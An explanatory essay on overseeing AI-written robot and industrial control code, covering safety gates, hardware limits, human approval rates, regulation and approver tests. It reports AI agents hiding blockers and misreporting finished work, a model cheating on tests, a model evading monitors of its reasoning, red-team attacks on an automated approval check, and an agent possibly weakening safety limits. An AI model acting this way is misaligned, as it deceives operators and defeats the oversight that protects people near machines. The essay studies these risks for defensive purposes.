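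Other monitors apply rules about the situation. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) describes one that checks some conditions before each action and others afterwards. If the robot breaks a rule, the monitor halts it and rejects all further actions, so the AI model that planned the task can't override the halt.

Software can also redirect a robot's movement instead of halting it. In *CSF* (2026), a Unitree G1 humanoid robot began to punch or kick an object, and a person then came into view. The software steered the rest of the movement towards a safe one, and the robot didn't complete the strike. The method doesn't yet redirect walking, so the robot could presumably still walk into someone.

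Some dangers don't depend on how a machine moves. *LabGuard* (2026) turns written laboratory rules into checks on a robot's actions, and can block a transfer that would mix hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient of bleach. The mixture gives off poisonous chlorine gas however slowly the robot pours. But the monitor needs correct information about what each container holds, so it can't reliably prevent such a mixture if a bottle is mislabeled. Similarly, the humanoid's software can only protect a person it has detected.

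### Safety hardware outside the program

If a clamp or monitor is part of the generated program, the next version might not include it. Industrial machines therefore usually have safety equipment that the ordinary control code can't switch off. An emergency stop button cuts power to the motors, either immediately or after braking them. A safety-rated controller can do the same automatically, for example when a guard opens or someone walks through a light beam. Such controllers typically process each signal on two separate channels and stop the machine if the results disagree. Many robot arms also have safety-rated limits on speed, force and position, which engineers set outside the robot's program and often protect with a password.

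Suppose an engineer connects the conveyor's guard switch to a safety controller that cuts power to the motor. The belt then loses power when the guard opens, whether it is running the faulty two-line program, the corrected one, or 10,000 lines that nobody has read. Safety hardware can therefore limit the harm from code that nobody understands. The operator has to understand the limits, but not everything the program might do. They can also test this limit by starting the belt empty, with their hands well away from it, and opening the guard to see whether the belt stops.

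A speed limit works in a similar way. The energy of a moving arm is proportional to the square of its speed, so slowing a gripper from 0.84 to 0.25 metres a second reduces its energy to about an eleventh. Many industrial robots are limited to 0.25 metres a second while somebody is programming them at close range. A lower speed also makes the emergency stop more useful. If a person takes half a second to press the button, the faster gripper travels 42 centimetres before it begins to brake, and the slower one about 12.

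### Dangers that the limits leave

A machine can still hurt someone while staying within every limit. A slow arm can trap a hand against a table, and a force that is harmless with a blunt gripper can cause a serious cut if the gripper is holding a knife. A program can drop a heavy part by opening the gripper at the wrong moment, or add ten times the right amount of a chemical at an acceptable speed. To choose suitable limits, a person has to know what the machine is holding, what it is working with and who might be nearby.

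A monitor that simply halts everything can also be dangerous. If a suction gripper loses power, it may drop what it is carrying, and if a cooling pump stops, the tank it cools may overheat. For such machines, an engineer has to work out a safe response in advance, such as keeping the suction on or starting a backup pump.

Limits can also become outdated or be disabled. A position limit that kept an arm away from people may no longer do so after someone moves a workbench, and staff may disable a light beam because it keeps interrupting production. A coding agent with access to the safety settings could weaken them to get its program to finish. It could also base both the program and the limits on the same wrong idea of the machine, as GPT-5.5 did with the program and properties for the gripper. The protection is much stronger if the agent can't change the safety settings and a person who knows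 the machine sets and tests them separately.

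## What human approval contributes to oversight

Simulations, proofs and safety equipment can reduce the danger, but a person still decides to start the machine. Companies and governments often treat that decision as a safeguard in itself and call it keeping a "human in the loop". How much protection it provides depends on what the person sees, understands and can do in response.

### Three conditions for catching a danger

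An approver prevents an accident only if they look at the relevant code or behaviour, recognise the danger, and have the time and authority to stop it. The chance that all this happens is a product of three probabilities:

P(catch) = P(look) × P(recognise, if they look) × P(stop, if they recognise)

Suppose a 300-line program contains one dangerous fault, equally likely to be on any line. An operator who reads 100 lines has a one in three chance of reading the faulty one. If they notice two thirds of the faults in the lines they read and can always refuse to run the program, their chance of catching the fault and stopping the program is 1/3 × 2/3 × 1, or about 22%. Two thirds is a high estimate for most operators. It is roughly what programmers achieved on short, unfamiliar programs in the mutation experiment by Oertel and colleagues.

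Approvers can fail in different ways, as these invented numbers show:

| Approver | Looks | Recognises the danger | Stops it in time | Catches it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skims a third of the code | 33% | 67% | 100% | 22% |
| Reads all the code | 100% | 67% | 100% | 67% |
| Reads all the code but can't program | 100% | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| Watches the first run beside the arm | 100% | 67% | 30% | 20% |

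People who skim the code and people who watch the robot arm do about equally badly, but they need different help. More reading time would help those who skim, though it would do very little for someone who can't program. People who watch the arm need a slower first run.

To find the conveyor's missing guard check, a reviewer has to do something other than read the code, such as run the belt in a simulation with the guard open.

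Authority can matter as much as time. A technician on a night shift may recognise a danger but start the line anyway because an order is late and only the production manager can delay it. If this happens one time in ten, the 22% in the example falls to 20%.

An operator who must approve a program can prevent an accident on a given day by finding just one dangerous fault, because that is enough to keep the machine switched off. If the program has three such faults and the operator has an independent 22% chance of catching each, they will find at least one 53% of the time and all three about 1% of the time. Any faults they miss become dangerous again once somebody fixes the ones they found and asks for a new approval.

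If 2% of new programs would otherwise cause an accident, an approver who catches 22% of the dangerous ones lowers that to about 1.6%. This benefit is modest, and it could disappear if the person who generated the program checks it less carefully because someone else will approve it.

### What approvers see

Kersting and Benndorf designed their PLC assistant so that an engineer stays in control of every step. It has four levels of access. At the lowest, it only answers questions. At the second, it writes code if the engineer asks for it. At the third, it compiles the code and lists any errors if the engineer starts that step. At the highest, it loads the program onto the PLC only after the engineer explicitly confirms.

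Requiring the engineer's confirmation prevents the assistant from changing a running plant on its own initiative, but it doesn't ensure that the engineer learns anything about the program's behaviour before confirming. In a sample dialogue, the engineer asks for a sequence of coloured discs, compiles the code, asks whether a black disc can also receive an insert, compiles the new version and loads it onto the PLC. Apart from the code and the assistant's explanations, the only evidence the engineer gets is a message that compilation succeeded. In Chen, Hu and colleagues' tests of AI-written PLC programs, about one in seven of the programs that compiled didn't behave like the reference program.

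While loading the program, the engineer also chooses to delete the values that the controller has stored. Suppose one of those values records that a disc is waiting at the insert station. If someone deletes it while the disc is still there, the program may treat the station as empty and send another disc. So the person who confirms this step has to know what is on the machine as well as what is in the code.

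Kersting and Benndorf acknowledge that checking whether a program works correctly requires tests with real hardware or an expert's review. Without user tests, we don't know whether the four levels make engineers more careful or only require more clicks. One possible improvement is to add a level between compiling and loading where the engineer watches the program run on a simulated plant with the insert station already occupied.

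Coding agents typically ask for approval one command at a time, which can tell the approver even less. A request might look like this:

`python3 run_arm.py`

The command runs a Python file. Someone who approves it approves every movement in the file, but the request doesn't show any of them. The agent can also rewrite the file and ask to run it again with the same command.

Approvers also rely on the agent's own account of its work, which may be incomplete. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that in two tests the new models failed more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls the behaviour "blocker deception".

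An omission like this could easily hide a danger in control code. Suppose an operator asks an agent to make the lift wait until the gripper's sensor detects a part. The agent can't find the sensor in the list of signals, so it uses a fixed wait of 150 milliseconds and reports that the program is finished. The operator then approves an open loop instead of the closed loop they requested. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu et al., 2025) describes this pattern of concealing a failure and doing something the user didn't request, and compares it to employees misleading their bosses to look good or avoid punishment.

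OpenAI's result suggests that operators should tell an agent to list what it couldn't do and which values it assumed. But the instructions in Codex reduced the omissions and may not have eliminated them, and OpenAI didn't test control code. An independent record is better evidence than the agent's own account. If the simulator lists every signal the program read, the operator can see that the gripper's sensor isn't on the list, whatever the agent reports.

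### How often people approve requests

The best published data on approvals come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which used to ask for users' approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people gradually stop paying attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests.

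The 97% approval rate is compatible with careful review. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, someone who reads every request carefully and rejects only the dangerous ones will approve 99.9% of them. Testing whether people notice danger requires showing them dangerous requests.

Anthropic tested whether people catch dangerous commands when asked to approve them. The 1,053 paid professional testers worked on code in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text on the screen changed, so nothing dangerous could run if the tester approved it. The testers caught the command 143 times (13.6%). An automated check, in which an AI system decides whether to block each action, caught 937 of the same commands (89%).

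The published figures also show what people added to the check:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Person rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the person and the check would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, which is about half a percentage point more than the check alone. People caught 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so the commands that the check missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

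Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after they had seen 50 or more requests. Fatigue is a natural explanation. Another is that people who click quickly get through more requests, so they may have made a larger share of the later decisions.

These results may not apply well to physical machines. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, while an operator standing next to a robot arm has a strong reason to pay attention. On the other hand, the test commands were obviously dangerous, and the danger would be harder to spot in a 150-millisecond wait. Anthropic also used the results to justify a change to its own product, and it doesn't report how often the check blocked harmless commands.

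Many users had already removed the approval step. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all approval requests. Of the people who used Claude Code from a command line, 43% had a rule that let it run any program in a language such as Python without asking. In practice, this is almost the same as allowing everything. Someone with such a rule wouldn't see the request to run `run_arm.py`.

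Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, versus 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own mode and may have chosen differently for risky projects, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment.

People responded very differently when Claude Code showed them a plan for a whole task, rejecting 39% of plans. They may have read the plans more carefully, or the plans may have differed more often from what they wanted. Either way, they can judge a plan. An operator who knows no Python can object to the plan "close the gripper, wait 150 milliseconds, lift" if they know that the gripper sometimes takes longer. Somebody still needs to check that the agent's program matches the plan.

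### What laws and standards require

Few current rules require anyone to understand a machine's ordinary control code. The rules mostly cover machine design, safety equipment and the competence of the people responsible for them.

The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, applies from 20 January 2027. It places most duties on manufacturers, who must design control systems so that errors in their logic don't lead to hazardous situations. An operator can take on a manufacturer's duties by changing a machine, including through software, in a way its maker didn't plan for. This applies only if the change creates a new hazard or increases a risk enough to require measures such as new guards. Robot makers expect their customers to write programs, so a new program will often not count as such a change, though one that sends an arm outside its guarded area might.

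Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (2024) requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it. This is the most explicit legal requirement for understanding, but it applies to the AI system, not the code that the system writes. A chat assistant that writes a robot program also isn't automatically high-risk. The category includes AI that serves as a safety component of a machine, which is a different role.

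ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots, was revised in 2025. It covers the design of robots and the workplaces around them, including risk assessment, safety functions and reduced robot speeds when people work close to a moving arm. These protections are meant to work regardless of which task program the robot runs.

IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, comes closest to requiring that people understand code. Its 2010 edition requires everyone responsible for such a system to be competent for their role. It also sets out how independent the system's assessors must be, and at the most demanding of its four safety levels they must belong to a separate organisation. Source code must be readable and understandable, and someone must review each module, but the standard includes no test of whether the reviewer understood it. The standard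 covers systems that perform a safety function, such as a circuit that cuts a conveyor's power when its guard opens, so an AI-written program that only sorts parts would usually fall outside it.

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is non-binding guidance for organisations that run critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued it jointly with other US agencies and agencies in six other countries. According to the guidance, language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial plants, and AI should have only limited active control without a human in the loop.

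CISA and its partners warn that staff may misread an AI's output or lose the skills to run equipment by hand. They recommend training people to check the output against other evidence, such as vibration, temperature or voltage readings, or what they see and hear. This advice is sensible for anyone who runs generated code, because it directs attention to the plant. But a reading can reveal a problem only once the program is running. The guidance also mainly covers AI systems that analyse data or recommend actions in a working plant, not models that write the plant's control code.

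### Whether approvers should have to understand the code

Some people think nobody should run a program on a machine without first showing that they understand it. The best argument for this is that tests and automated reviews check for dangers somebody has already thought of, while a person who understands both the program and the machine can notice a danger that nobody listed. That person can also respond sensibly when something unexpected happens. A firm whose staff don't understand its programs may discover this during an emergency, when there is no time to learn.

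Careful reading is slow, however, and the trained readers in Basili and Selby's experiment still missed nearly half of the faults. The requirement would also exclude many people who know the machine well but can't program. OpenAI relies on users to oversee its coding agents. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that, in its documentation for GPT-5.6, the company stresses the importance of supervising the agent's work on long tasks. Transformer doubts that this does much for users who don't know basic programming concepts.

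It is more reasonable to require people to understand how a program behaves than to require them to understand every line. A maintenance technician who can say what the belt will do when the guard opens has more useful knowledge than a programmer who can explain the syntax.

A second view is that people should approve tested behaviour and ignore the code. Code can injure people only through what a machine does, and a simulation shows that behaviour more directly than the code does. People already buy factory machines after watching them run, without reading their software. The maintenance technician could take part in this kind of approval as an equal.

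Tests cover only some of the situations a program can meet. A program with ten on-off inputs has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible input combinations in a single scan, and 1,024³, or more than a billion, possible sequences over three scans. Formal verification can cover all of them, but only for rules that somebody has written down. An approval of behaviour therefore has to state its limits, such as "tested with boxes up to 200 millimetres tall and a gripper that closes within 0.2 seconds". It also has to expire when anyone changes the program, even by one number.

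The third option is to have other AI models review the code. A model can read 10,000 lines without fatigue, and Anthropic's automated check worked as well late in a session as early on. If a human approver adds only half a percentage point to the catch rate, their time is probably better spent on something like measuring how quickly the gripper closes.

This argument is strong for the kind of command that Anthropic tested. Anthropic's check looks mainly for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed at something outside the user's own environment, and these can often be recognised from the command and its context. But the danger in control code tends to depend on facts about the plant. Facts about the environment also mattered in Anthropic's work with the safety company Apollo Research, which wrote attacks designed to get past the check. Anthropic then strengthened the check, mostly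 by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. An AI reviewer of robot code would similarly need information about where the table is, how heavy the part is and who might walk past.

An AI reviewer can also share the author's mistakes, as when GPT-5.5 misread the gripper signal in both a program and its properties. A different model might have made a different mistake, but it would have worked from the same ambiguous description. Agents may also get better at avoiding detection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, discusses OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra evaded monitors of its written reasoning better than its predecessor in some tests. A reviewer that examines the simulated movement is harder to mislead than one that relies on the agent's reasoning or summary.

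For a light robot arm behind a guard, having a person approve tested behaviour after an AI review seems better than requiring somebody to understand every line of code. The guard limits the harm if both the person and the AI miss something. The case for requiring people to show that they understand the code is much stronger for a drone over a crowd or a chemical dosing system, where separate equipment may not be able to contain a mistake. Anthropic makes a similar exception for its own check, recommending that people still review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

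### A test before sign-off

A firm that wants approvers to demonstrate understanding could ask them to predict what a program will do. Before the first run, an operator might get these questions:

- Someone opens the guard while the belt is running. Does the belt stop?
- They close the guard again. Does the belt restart by itself?
- The gripper takes 0.2 seconds to close instead of 0.1. Does the lift wait for it?
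- The robot starts a metre closer to the table. Does it stop before it gets there?
- The power fails while the gripper is holding a part. Does the part fall?

After the operator predicts what the machine will do in each situation, a simulator runs the situation and shows what happens. The correct answers should come from the simulator rather than the AI that wrote the program, because the AI might repeat its own mistake. Somebody who knows the machine should choose the situations. Otherwise, a case such as an open guard may be missing from both the test and the program.

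An operator can correctly predict what an unsafe program will do. For example, an operator who says that the belt will keep running with the guard open has understood the two-line conveyor program, but should refuse to run it. The test therefore also needs a question about whether the result is acceptable in each situation.

Someone who guesses on five yes-or-no questions has a 1 in 32 chance, or about 3%, of getting them all right. If the firm allows one mistake, the chance of passing rises to 6 in 32, or about 19%. Asking people to describe the movement would make guessing harder but marking slower. If each test takes ten minutes, a workshop that runs 100 new programs a year would spend about 17 hours a year on testing. Building a simulation that can determine the correct answers would probably take far longer.

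Planted faults measure something different, namely how well an approver finds problems in practice. Someone puts known faults into a copy of the program and counts how many the approver reports. The results can also provide an estimate of how many real faults there are:

Estimated real faults = real faults found / share of planted faults found

If an approver finds six of ten planted faults and three real ones, the estimated number of real faults is 3/0.6, or five, so two remain in the program. With only ten planted faults, this estimate is very rough. The approver's true catch rate could plausibly be from 26% to 88%, which would put the number of real faults between about three and eleven. If the approver finds 60 out of 100 over several months, the plausible range narrows to 50% to 70%. The estimate also assumes that the planted faults are as hard to find as the real ones. A reversed condition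 is easy to plant, but catching one is little evidence that an approver would notice a missing guard check.

The main risk of testing reviewers with planted faults is that a fault reaches the machine. Anthropic avoided this by changing only what its testers saw, and a workshop could do the same by showing the faulty copy of the code on a screen not connected to the controller. The faults would also need to appear at unpredictable times, since people search harder when they know there is something to find.

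Both kinds of test would take time away from other checks, and only an experiment could show whether people who pass them have fewer accidents. Operators could also easily get the answers from someone else. If they can ask a chat assistant what the belt will do, the firm may be testing the assistant's answers rather than the operators' understanding.
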